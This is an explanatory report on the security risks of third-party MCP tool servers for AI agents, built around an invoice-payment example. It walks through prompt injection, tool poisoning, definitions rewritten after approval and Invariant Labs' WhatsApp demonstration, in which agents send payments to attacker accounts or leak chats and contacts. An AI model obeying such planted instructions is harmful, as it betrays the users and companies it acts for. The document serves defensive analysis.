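# Security risks of third-party tool servers for autonomous AI agents

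## How an agent uses a third-party tool server

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to do things like search a database or pay a bill. A tool server is a program that provides functions agents can call to do these things. It can run on the user's own computer or somebody else's, and it is third-party if someone other than the agent's operator wrote it or runs it.

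The host is the application that sits between the model and the tool servers. It runs the model, connects to the servers, and decides what to ask and show the user. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are both hosts. Most agents reach tool servers through one open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The main attraction of a standard is that it reduces the number of connectors needed. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, from the Japanese technology site @IT, says that n models and m services need n × m separate connectors if every pair has its own, but roughly n + m if everyone supports the same protocol. For ten models and fifty services, that is 500 connectors compared with about 60.

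Connecting a tool server looks a lot like importing a software library, which is ready-made code that a programmer builds into a program. Companies have imported third-party code for decades and have practices for doing it safely. Whether those practices are enough for a tool server depends on what happens when an agent calls it.

### History and scale

MCP began at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026), Soria Parra pitched the idea to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released the protocol that November. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents it as a response to developers having to build a new connection for every data source. According to Olvera's *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025), it was originally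 meant only to let Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would do the same. In December, Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined. The 2024 version, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* as a "stateful session protocol", opened each connection with a handshake between host and server, after which the server could remember the session. On 28 July 2026 the maintainers published a revision that removed both the handshake and protocol-level sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it. If a server has to remember something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, it returns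 a reference that the model passes back later.

Figures for the protocol's use are large but hard to interpret. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits, the code from which developers build hosts and servers, in the thirty days to 23 November 2026. The figure for November 2025 was a little over 90 million, and in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) put it at close to half a billion. An automated build can download the same kit many times a day, so these totals do not show how many users there are. The number of tool calls would be a better measure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) puts tool calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level. This figure shows growth rather than volume, and it comes from the organisation that looks after the protocol.

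Counts of available servers vary by source. Anthropic claims more than 10,000 connectors for Claude, but Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* notes that this number has not been independently verified. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), from the commercial tracker AgentMarketIndex, listed 78,140 servers in early December 2026, nearly all of them from the protocol's official registry. The tracker could measure installs for only 24,806, leaving most without a usage figure. Ten listings accounted for about 65 per cent of the 99 million installs it measured over thirty days, while those below the top 200 averaged roughly 600 installs a month.

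### One call from start to end

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers, whose invoices arrive as PDF files in a shared folder. The company connects the agent to two tool servers. The first is a document server, written and run by an outside vendor, that opens the files and returns their contents. The second is the company's own accounting server, which can look up suppliers and make payments from the company's bank account. By September 2025, Olvera had already described a similar setup, in which Claude connects to both email and Stripe, a payment service. Someone in accounts then asks the agent to pay whatever falls due this week.

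The host has connected to both servers through separate clients, the components that each maintain one connection, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes. Since the July revision, the host can send a server its first real request without an introductory exchange and deal with an error if one comes back. It can also ask first which protocol versions and features the server supports. Servers normally report their own name and version too, but the protocol does not verify either, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* advises against relying on them for security decisions.

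Next, the host asks each server for its list of tools, and each server sends back a set of tool definitions. A definition from the document server might consist of the name `read_invoice`, a sentence or two of plain English about what the tool does and when to use it, and an input format that requires an invoice number. The vendor writes the whole definition. The host then merges the definitions from every server into one list for the model, which includes both `read_invoice` and the accounting server's `create_payment`. In *MCP in production*, Kearns (2026) explains that hosts typically include the tool names and input formats with every request to the model, because the model's interface retains nothing from one request to the next. Kearns cites a server for the code-hosting site GitHub whose 40 tools added about 10 to 15 kilobytes at every turn. Hosts with many servers can instead load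 definitions as needed.

The model reads the employee's request and the list of tools, then produces a short structured piece of text with the name of a tool and the values to fill in, in this case `read_invoice` and invoice 2291. The model only produces this text; the host sends the actual call to the document server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that no programmer wrote code telling the program to open invoice 2291 at this point, or to open it before looking up the supplier. The model's choices can be strange. Kearns reports a GitHub workflow in which the agent only had to scan changes to local files, but called a tool for searching repositories 342 times in a single run, which was 58 per cent of all its calls. Before sending a call, the host may ask the user to approve it, a step that the specification recommends but does not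 require.

The document server runs its code and returns a result, usually text, though the protocol also allows images, audio, links and structured data. A server can also ask for more input, such as a confirmation from the user, in which case the host repeats the call with the answer attached. The raw result is what the server returned before anything shortened or rephrased it. In this example, it is the content of the invoice: the supplier's name, an amount of 4,200 euros, a bank account number, and whatever else the supplier printed on the page.

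The host adds this to the model's input, and the model generates a call to `create_payment`, with the amount and account number copied from the invoice. The accounting server makes the payment and returns a confirmation, and the cycle repeats with the next invoice. When none remain, the model writes the employee a short summary, for example that it paid fourteen invoices for a total of 31,000 euros.

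The two servers never exchange messages, and the document server may have no record that the accounting server exists. The model connects them by reading what one returns and writing what the other receives.

### Prompt injection

When the model decides on a payment, its working memory holds the employee's request, definitions from two organisations and an invoice from a third, all as text. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a supplier might print a sentence on an invoice telling the reader to send the money to a different account. A clerk would treat that as a claim by the supplier to check or ignore. A model may do the same, or it may comply. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes the general problem as outputs that later systems take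 for "executable prompts rather than passive content".

Such text could come from the supplier, but the document server could also add it to a result, and a tool definition can contain it too, which is called tool poisoning. A false bank account number is a different problem. If the document server returns the wrong number and the model sends a payment to it, the model has acted on bad data, as an ordinary program would, and has not followed a stray instruction.

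Some servers supply instructions by design. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in November 2026 that lets servers provide "skills" alongside their tools. A skill is a set of written directions, such as a step-by-step procedure for one organisation's account. Diario TI reports that Claude loads skills when it needs them and that they update together with the server, so the user installs nothing. Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian already offer them. The model is supposed to follow this text, and the vendor can rewrite it. Diario TI also notes that Anthropic's announcement does not explain how anyone reviews the instructions.

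### Local and remote servers

The document server in the example is remote. It runs on the vendor's machines, and the host reaches it over the internet. The vendor could also have offered it as a local server, a program that the company downloads and the host starts on the employee's computer. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives examples of both kinds: a local server that reads local files, and a remote server that the error-monitoring service Sentry runs on its own platform. A local server typically serves a single client, while a remote server typically serves many at once.

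A local server is a program on the company's own disk, so the company can inspect it, keep a copy of a particular version, or run it in a restricted environment. But it runs on the employee's machine, usually with the employee's own permissions, so unless someone restricts it, it can open files that have nothing to do with invoices. With a remote server, the company sees the definitions and the results but never the code, while the vendor sees every request and document the server handles. The NSA advises organisations to run servers locally where they can.

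Local and remote servers also receive credentials differently. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, local servers should take them from the environment, which in practice means settings the program receives when it starts, such as a secret key. Remote servers should use the protocol's authorisation framework, through which the host obtains an access token, a string that lets whoever holds it act on an account. Some local servers do little more than forward requests to a service on the internet. A company using one runs a third party's program on its own machine and also relies on third-party code running elsewhere that it cannot see.

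### Beside a software library

Instead of using an agent, the company could have had a programmer write a payment program that uses a library to read PDF files. The program would call the library at a line the programmer chose, get back an amount and an account number, and pass them to the function that makes the payment. A stranger wrote the library too, and its code could be as carelessly written or as malicious as any tool server's.

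| | Software library | Third-party tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses each call | A programmer, in advance, in the source code | The model, as it works, from the task and the tool definitions |
| Whose code runs where | The library author's code, inside the company's program | Local: the server author's code, as a separate program on the user's machine. Remote: the provider's code, on machines the provider controls |
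| What can change later | The code, when someone installs a new version | Local: the code, when someone installs a new version, and the definitions it sends. Remote: code and definitions, whenever the provider changes them |
| What credentials it receives | Usually none of its own; it can use those the program holds | Local: keys from its environment. Remote: often an access token; it may also hold credentials of its own |
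| Who reads the output | The program, which handles it by fixed rules | The model; the user may see only the model's account of it |

A company can pin a library or the code of a local server, which means fixing it to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. It cannot do this with a remote server, because it does not hold the code. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change, and a server that supports change notices should send them to hosts that have asked for them. These notices only cover changes to the list, so if the vendor rewrites the code behind `read_invoice` without changing the definition, no notice goes out. The NSA found that a server that users had already approved could often gain new capabilities or reach new data without further approval.

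The last row has a partial exception. A server can declare an output format for a tool, and the host should then check results against it, so that an amount field holds only a number. Free-text fields, such as the payment terms on an invoice, still hold whatever text the server puts there.

A remote tool server also resembles an older technology, the ordinary web service that a conventional program calls over the internet. Both kinds of provider run code that the customer never sees, can change it at any time, and often receive a key to the customer's account. With a conventional program, however, a programmer decides when to call the service, and the program's own code handles the reply.

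## The view that a tool server is one more software dependency

A dependency is software that a program needs and someone else maintains. On one view, a tool server is simply another dependency, so a company that connects one takes on the same kind of risk as with any library and can manage it with its existing practices. The argument for this view starts from how much a library can do once a program has loaded it.

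The payment program described above uses a library to read PDF invoices. The library runs inside the program, so it normally has all the program's permissions. If the program holds the key to the company's bank account, the library can read the key and send it to a stranger. It can also call the payment function. It can do these things before the program uses it to read an invoice, because a library's code can run as soon as the program loads it. Most libraries also bring in other libraries, written by people the programmer has probably never heard of, and these have the same permissions.

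The remote document server has access to much less than the library does. It runs on the vendor's machines and receives only what the host sends it, while the bank credentials stay with the accounting server. A dishonest vendor could keep copies of the invoices or return a false account number, as a malicious library could, but the vendor's code could not read the bank credentials or the other files on the employee's computer. If the danger of third-party code depends on what the code can reach directly, the company becomes safer when it replaces the library with the remote server.

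A local server falls between the two. It runs as a separate program and does not share the host's memory, but it can usually open any file the employee can. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of research on the protocol's security, relays a warning that people confuse local programs with remote servers and so misjudge the privileges of each.

Libraries also change. One that has been harmless for years can turn malicious in its next version if its maintainer turns dishonest or someone takes over the maintainer's account. Programmers therefore already know the problem posed by a tool server that changes after a user has approved it. Attackers can also publish new packages that are malicious from the start. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 attack in which three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript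 code, stole credentials from thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor that is also an MCP host. The paper mentions the attack as a warning about tool servers, but the attack it describes used only ordinary software packages.

### Who holds the view

The most official support for this view comes from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advises organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". The agencies reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems.

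Some security companies hold the same view about MCP in particular. Jeremy Brown, chief technology officer of GitGuardian, told Assured Intelligence (2026) that companies should treat the protocol as "a supply-chain control problem". A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program from outside, including its dependencies' own dependencies.

The agencies support the view only up to a point. They warn that tools can send "potentially arbitrary instructions back to the LLM", and that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They therefore recommend writing tool descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language. A PDF library needs no such rule, because its description has no effect on which functions a finished program calls. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a far stricter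 limit than companies apply to libraries in general. So they advise extending the existing framework to cover what agents need.

### Ordinary flaws in server code

If tool servers are ordinary software, they should have the same kinds of flaws as other software, and the same tools should find them. Hasan and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2025. They collected 1,899 open-source servers from Anthropic's list and from a GitHub search for code that used the protocol's development kits. They dropped every project with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, which left 583. They scanned these with SonarQube, a widely used program for static analysis, which examines source code without running it.

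SonarQube flagged at least one vulnerability in 42 servers, or 7.2 per cent. Half of the 42 had exposed credentials in their files, such as a working key for a paid AI service. In the five projects with the most findings, 85 per cent of the flaws were in deployment files, and MCP was only a secondary feature of the software.

Hasan and colleagues compare their figure of 7.2 per cent for tool servers with earlier research, in which 46 per cent of Python packages had at least one security issue and 40 per cent of npm packages depended on code with known vulnerabilities. The comparison does not show that tool servers are safer than libraries. The npm figure counts flaws in a package's dependencies, while SonarQube scanned the servers' own code. The servers were also small, with a median of 925 lines against 21,168 for open-source projects in general, so each had less code that could contain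 a flaw.

The same study is often cited for how common tool poisoning is, because its abstract gives a rate of 5.5 per cent. That figure represents four of the 73 servers on which the researchers managed to run a different scanner. They had chosen their sample for a margin of error of ten percentage points, which is larger than the rate they found. The scanner read only the tool descriptions, so it missed a server for Apple's Notes app that required access to the user's entire disk. The researchers noticed that requirement while installing the server.

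In a more recent study, *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) tested servers by running them against a fuzzer, a program that sends another program large numbers of unusual or hostile inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool can return normally after doing something it should not have done. ToFu therefore uses the tool's definition to infer what each input means and what the tool should refuse. For example, if the definition describes an input as a file within the user's workspace, ToFu requests files outside it and checks whether the tool opens them.

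Ananto and colleagues started from a catalogue of 13,875 entries and ended with 273 servers that they could install and that completed at least one call. ToFu reported 508 possible flaws in them. The researchers checked these by hand, rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws affecting 343 tools in 118 servers. Many servers had dropped out earlier because they needed a login or an outside service, so the sample underrepresents the servers that a company would connect to its accounts.

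Nearly all of the 253 belong to types that programmers knew well before agents existed. In the largest group, 115, a tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display, which matters mainly if something like a web page displays it. Another 64 are path traversals, in which an input leads the tool to a file outside its permitted folder. In 58 cases, an input could write false entries into a log. Only three are command injections, in which the input runs as a command on the machine. The total therefore sounds worse than it is, though a path traversal can be serious in a server that runs with an employee's permissions.

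Hostile input reaches a tool server differently than it reaches a library, because the model, not a programmer, chooses what to send. Ananto and colleagues showed in six agent frameworks that an attacker who can get a model to repeat a piece of text can get the framework to treat it as a tool call, with inputs of the attacker's choosing. A defender of the dependency view can reply, correctly in principle, that tool server developers should distrust their input, as web developers have had to do for decades. But according to Ananto and colleagues, many tools rely on the model to send safe values, and a company that connects somebody else's server inherits that assumption.

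Other scans give very different totals. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 listings from nine registries and flagged potential vulnerabilities in 2,818 of the 4,292 local open-source servers for which it obtained static-analysis results. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used an AI agent to search more than 19,000 repositories, and the agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in its first run. The totals differ partly because the studies looked at different servers, but Ananto and colleagues also ran other scanners on their own 273 servers.

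| Who scanned | Servers | Method | Servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | Static analysis with SonarQube | 42 (7%) |
| *My Credentials, Please* | 4,292 | Static analysis for potential flaws | 2,818 (66%) |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | Hostile inputs, then checks by hand | 118 (43%) |
| Ananto and colleagues | The same 273 | Static analysis with CodeQL | 95 (35%) |
| Ananto and colleagues | The same 273 | Cisco's scanner for MCP servers | 46 (17%) |

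Two scanners can flag similar numbers of servers but disagree about which ones. When Ananto and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 review the same 273 servers, it flagged 119, almost exactly as many as ToFu, but only 71 servers were on both lists. They also cite Chen (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, for the finding that scanners disagree widely. One reason is that scanners measure different things. On a server for Google's office software, CodeQL raised 59 alerts based on patterns in the code, while ToFu raised none and could get only one of the server's tools to work without a Google account.

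The scans support the claim that tool servers have the usual kinds of flaws. They don't show whether tool servers have more flaws than libraries, because nobody in these studies ran the same scanner on comparable samples of both.

### The flaws in Anthropic's Git server

A well-known publisher does not guarantee a secure server either. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that Hasan and colleagues classed as official, meaning that a company maintained them for its own platform. But the security company Cyata reported flaws in Anthropic's server for Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. This was a reference server, meant as a model for other developers. According to CloudTweaks (2026), Anthropic accepted the reports in September 2025 and released fixes in December, six months after the discovery.

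CloudTweaks argues that a flaw in a reference server is worse than one elsewhere because developers copy it, and that everyone who built on the server in those months built on a broken foundation. This is probably too strong, since a developer who copied only the general structure may not have copied the faulty lines, but the worry about copying is reasonable. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covered 8,401 projects, describes "supply-chain monocultures", meaning many servers that depend on the same code and so share its flaws. Programmers have had the same problem with popular libraries.

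### The dispute over local server start-up

A larger argument began in April 2026 over the code that starts local servers. A host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. The command names a program and any settings to pass to it. The host and server then exchange messages through the program's standard input and output (STDIO). OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claims that the official development kits in every programming language have a systemic vulnerability because they run whatever command the configuration names.

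Researchers at OX, a security company, found the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let users set up their own tool servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that any command a user entered ran on the machine behind the service. If the command didn't start a tool server, the user got an error message, but the command had already run. OX first suspected LangChain, whose adapter GPT Researcher used, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original code.

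LangChain and Anthropic both told OX that this was "expected behavior". Anthropic also said it was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to tell developers that they should use STDIO adapters with caution and were responsible for securing the code. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports a similar answer from the makers of code editors, who say that users must decide whether to trust the workspace they open.

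Anthropic has a good argument for the case it describes. This code is meant to start a program, and someone who configures a server on their own computer could have typed the same command into a terminal. Most programming languages have a function that starts other programs, and if a website passes a visitor's text to that function, programmers blame the website rather than the language.

The reply about permission doesn't cover GPT Researcher, however, because the person who entered the command didn't own the machine, and nobody asked the owner for permission. OX also found the same mistake in other products. Its researchers ran commands on six live services of companies with paying customers, made more than 30 disclosures, and obtained ten entries rated high or critical in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. If that many developers make the same mistake with the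 same function, the function is probably too easy to misuse, even if it works as intended.

OX Security's larger figures deserve less weight. The company says the design exposes more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers to complete takeover. But the number of downloads is not the number of exposed machines, and an attacker still needs some way to influence the command, which most people running a local server on a laptop do not give strangers.

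OX proposes a modest remedy. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads its research team, told TechTalks that the kits could block arbitrary commands by default and require developers who need them to set an option whose name makes the danger plain. This would have forced the developers of GPT Researcher to think about what they were allowing. Some risk would remain, because the permitted commands would presumably have to include the common ones that download and start a package, and the package could contain anything.

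This dispute is relevant to the dependency view because the attack on GPT Researcher needs no language model. A person supplies a command and a machine runs it. OX and Anthropic disagree about whether the developer who writes shared code or the developer who uses it should prevent this, and people have long had the same argument about libraries.

### Reviewing and pinning local code

The dependency view also comes with remedies. A company should review the server's code, pin its version, get it from a trusted registry, check its signature and run it in a restricted environment. All of these steps are possible for a local server.

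A typical server is easier to review than most software because it is short. A programmer could read its 925 lines in an afternoon, although the libraries it imports may be much longer. Scanners help, but they disagree with one another, so a clean result from one is weak evidence. Someone also has to judge what each tool is for. Another scanner that Ananto and colleagues tried reported successful attacks on four tools, but those tools were designed to run whatever code or commands they were given and were working as intended.

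Pinning then ensures that the reviewed code is the code that runs. Besides the version number, the company should preferably record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If the publisher or an intruder changes the file, the hash changes too, and the installer can refuse the file. The company should pin the server's own dependencies in the same way, because otherwise a library can change while the server stays the same. A configuration that names a package without a version gives no such protection, because the host may fetch a newer release the next time it starts the server.

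Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. A company that pinned Anthropic's Git server in the autumn of 2025 kept the faults that Cyata had reported until it updated the pin to the December release. The Five Eyes agencies therefore ask for approved versions only and for up-to-date components, though the two requirements are in tension. To meet both, someone has to follow security notices and review each new version before adopting it.

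The existing system of notices already covers tool servers to some extent. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 35 vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue that affect open-source servers. A search of 100 GitHub repositories for further reports brought the total to 53, in 45 servers. The paper proposes rewriting a tool's description so that the model avoids unsafe calls, a remedy that libraries do not have. This might be quicker than repairing the code, but it only works if the model follows the description, and the faulty code is still there for an attacker who can control what the model sends.

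### Registries and signatures

A registry is useful if someone checks what goes into it. A listing in a public registry of tool servers mostly shows that the server exists. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* classed more than half of the projects it examined from six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. Names are unreliable too. Ananto and colleagues found two servers called applescript-mcp from different owners. Attackers publish malicious libraries under names that look legitimate, and the Five Eyes agencies warn of the same "squatting" with tools.

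The agencies advise each organisation to keep its own registry of trusted components and let agents use only approved tools and versions. This works for a local server as it does for a library. The company stores the reviewed file and installs from its own copy. For a remote server, the registry can record the provider's name and address, but it can't reliably record the version the provider is running.

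A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't changed since it was signed. This protects a company from an intruder who swaps files on a download site, but not from a dishonest publisher or an intruder who has also stolen the signing key, because the malicious file then has a valid signature. Signing also doesn't prevent flaws in the publisher's own code. If Anthropic had signed every release of its Git server before December 2025, the releases containing the flaws would still have had valid signatures.

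An encrypted connection gives a similar assurance about a remote server. The host can confirm that it has reached the vendor's address, but not what code is running there. Ananto and colleagues mention a proposal by Ding and colleagues to narrow this gap with "attested, expiring capability leases" for remote tools. Attestation generally means that a machine provides cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. A customer would still need someone to review that software, and the vendor would have to agree to the arrangement.

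### What pinning cannot do for a remote server

Suppose the company reviews the document server's tool definitions in March and stores a hash of them. In April the vendor rewrites the description of `read_invoice`. The host hashes the new definitions, finds that the result differs from the stored hash, and can stop until someone reviews the change. This check is useful for both local and remote servers.

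In May the vendor changes the code behind `read_invoice` so that the tool keeps a copy of every invoice, or alters one account number in a thousand. The definition stays the same, so the hash still matches. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of such changes across the protocol's servers, calls the general problem "silent drift".

The company can test for some of this by sending invoices whose contents it knows and comparing the results. Such tests would catch an error that affects every document. They would probably miss one altered account number in a thousand, and they cannot reveal copies that the vendor keeps on its own machines. A malicious server could also work correctly until its customers trust it. Ananto and colleagues note that other researchers have begun to study this possibility.

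This limits the dependency view, but the same problem exists with conventional web services. Companies that use them rely on the provider's reputation, a contract, perhaps an outside audit, and on sending as little data as possible. People who hold the dependency view can adopt those practices for remote tool servers and keep most of their position. They do have to accept that a remote server is best compared to a supplier, and that the practices used to manage libraries cover only part of what it requires.

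### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what a program can access, such as to a single folder and no network connection. It's the only remedy on the list that can reduce the damage from a flaw nobody has found. While Ananto and colleagues were testing servers, one deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path out of its assigned folder, a third closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and a fourth started new processes without limit. They ran each test in a sandbox with a read-only file system and a private temporary folder to contain this kind of damage.

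In ordinary use, a sandbox has to allow the access a server needs to do its job. A local version of the document server needs only the invoice folder, so the company could sandbox it tightly without losing anything. The Apple Notes server is harder to confine because it needed access to the whole disk to reach the Notes database. A server that works with an online account needs a network connection and a credential, and the sandbox can't control what the account's provider lets the holder of that credential do.

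A remote server runs outside the company's computers, so it is already effectively sandboxed. But the document server still returns text that the model reads. If a supplier has printed an instruction on an invoice, even a reviewed, pinned, signed and sandboxed server will pass it on accurately, and the accounting server will accept whatever payment the model then requests.

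## The view that a tool server is a larger exposure than a library

The second view holds that a tool server exposes a company to more risk than a library does, because the server supplies text as well as code, and the text can influence what the agent does with other vendors' servers. A model can receive a stranger's instruction even through a server whose code has no flaws.

A library also comes with text, such as comments and a manual. These may mislead a programmer, but the finished payment program never reads them, so a dishonest author has to write harmful code. In an agent, the model chooses each payment after reading one input, and the document server's vendor writes part of that input. The vendor therefore has some influence over `create_payment`, even though its server has no connection to the accounting server or credentials for it.

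The vendor's text can reach the model through a tool definition, a returned result, or a definition that changes after the user approves the server.

### Tool poisoning

Suppose the vendor adds a rule to the description of `read_invoice` saying that payments to suppliers must go through a certain clearing account. The host puts this description into the model's input with all the others. When the employee asks the agent to pay an invoice, the model may write the clearing account's number into its call to `create_payment`. The accounting server gets a well-formed request from an authorised agent and makes the payment.

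The model has some reason to follow a rule like this, because honest descriptions also contain rules. A vendor might tell the agent to look up a supplier before paying, or to use a different tool for scanned documents, and the agent works better if the model complies. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, encountered this overlap when they wrote a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions. It flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, and six of the nine only mentioned a related tool on the same server. It also missed 25 of the 45 attacks in their test. The protocol has no field that marks which sentences describe a tool and which give instructions, so a host can't easily treat them differently.

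Sometimes the poisoned tool itself does the harm. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, illustrates the attack with the example of a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also takes a third input, and its description includes an instruction to fill that input with the contents of a private file. The tool sends the file to the attacker and then returns the correct sum.

In the invoice example, however, the poisoned tool doesn't need to run, because the model reads its description as soon as the host loads the list. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed all the test attacks in *MCPTox* this way, with a legitimate tool carrying out the harmful action. They point out that a call to a trusted tool looks less suspicious, and that a permission system that restricts new tools won't stop it.

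### Instructions in returned results

Either the supplier or the document vendor could put the same rule about a clearing account in a raw result. The host passes the result to the model because the model needs the invoice's contents to pay it.

A model has to act on some requests in a tool result, so it can't protect itself by ignoring them all. An invoice, for example, is a request for payment, with an amount, a deadline and an account number, and the employee wants the agent to act on it. The model has to do so while disregarding any sentence requesting, say, a copy of the supplier list. It has to tell the two requests apart using only its input, some of which the attacker wrote.

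Anyone who can send the company an invoice can get text into the model's input, even if they have never written a tool server.

This risk isn't unique to tool servers, since the supplier's sentence would also reach the model if the company's programmer extracted the invoices with an ordinary PDF library and gave the text to a model. The risk depends mostly on whether the program contains a model. A dishonest library author could also insert text, but the company could find the code that did it. A remote vendor can insert a sentence into a single response, and the company has only that response to inspect.

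### Change after approval

When a user approves a server, they judge the tools it offers that day. In the invoice example, the vendor could provide a harmless description of `read_invoice` while the company is reviewing the server, then add the rule about the clearing account a few weeks later. The next time the host starts, it requests the tool list again and passes the new description to the model. The protocol allows such changes so that honest vendors can improve their tools, and the server and the tool's name stay the same.

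Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents, and found that none compared a tool's new description with the previous one. They reported the problem to the maintainers of the MCP development kit, who rejected the report and replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The maintainers are right that a dishonest server won't announce its own change, but the host can detect the change itself by comparing the new description's hash with a stored one.

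### The WhatsApp demonstration

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes two experiments that together use all of these routes. In the first, the user's agent ran in Cursor and had a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The user also connected a second server, controlled by the researchers, that offered a random fact of the day. Its description was harmless, and the user approved it.

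The second time this server started, it sent a different description that contained a false rule about how to send WhatsApp messages. When the user later asked the agent to send a message, the model followed the rule, addressing the message to the researchers' number and including the user's earlier chats.

The attack didn't require the agent to call the fact-of-the-day tool, and the two servers exchanged no data. WhatsApp's encryption made no difference, because the trusted server sent the message from the user's own account. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the beginning of the text. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have stopped the attack, because the server only sent a description. Pinning the server's version would not have stopped it either, because the same version contained both descriptions. A programmer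 who read the code would have found the second description.

Invariant Labs adds that an attacker could activate the change only briefly, or only for certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace. A malicious library can contain similar conditions, but its users have copies of the code that investigators can examine afterwards. After an attack by a remote server, investigators may find only the harmless description, unless the host recorded what it received.

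For the second experiment, the researchers needed no server of their own. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, the trusted server returned this message, and the model passed on the user's contacts. This attack was harder, because the text from the first experiment didn't work until the researchers rewrote it to fit the format of the tool result. They suggest that models may learn to give tool results less authority than tool definitions, or that results are less prominent in the input.

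Wang and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that a result is more prominent because the model read it last. When they moved attacks written for results into tool descriptions, 0.1 per cent succeeded against one model, compared with 41.8 per cent of attacks written for descriptions. Neither experiment settles which place is more dangerous. In both, the text failed when the researchers moved it unchanged, so an attack probably has to be written for the place where the model will read it.

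Invariant Labs doesn't report how often its attacks worked, and it used the article to advertise its own security product. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible in 2025, but estimates of how likely it is to succeed have to come from later benchmarks.

### The NSA's judgement

The strongest official support for this view comes from the NSA, which concluded in a May 2026 information sheet that agentic systems, especially those that use MCP, introduce "novel and systemic risks that established cyber defense strategies do not adequately address".

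The agency gives several reasons. Agents can call new tools while running, so nobody may have examined the combination beforehand. Components often accept each other's output without checking it. Material from different tasks can mix in the model's input, and the client can share information among servers that have no direct connection. These conditions let a document vendor influence a payment in the invoice example.

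The NSA also argues that an organisation can't fix these faults one by one where two programs meet, because a small mismatch at one stage can become exploitable at another. In its example of a travel assistant, one agent might connect a request with an earlier email about holiday plans, while another treats the request as new. An attacker who knows this can prepare the earlier material so that the agent later reaches an unsafe result.

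One of the sheet's reasons is weaker. It describes MCP as reversing a familiar pattern because servers carry out queries and actions for connected clients, but ordinary web services have long done the same. The sheet also lists the WhatsApp demonstration among its real-world examples, although researchers staged it.

The NSA doesn't directly say that a tool server is a larger exposure than a library, because it doesn't compare the two. It still considers authentication, authorisation and input validation necessary, and it expects organisations to apply most of its recommendations with standard tools such as filtering proxies. It also refers readers to the Five Eyes guidance, which puts AI security inside established frameworks. The two documents are compatible if existing defences are necessary but insufficient for agents, which is probably the fairest reading of both.

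### The first measurements

Wang and colleagues published the first systematic benchmark of tool poisoning in August 2025. They used language models to draft 1,348 malicious test cases for 45 real servers with a total of 353 tools, then checked each case by hand. In each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the calls it made.

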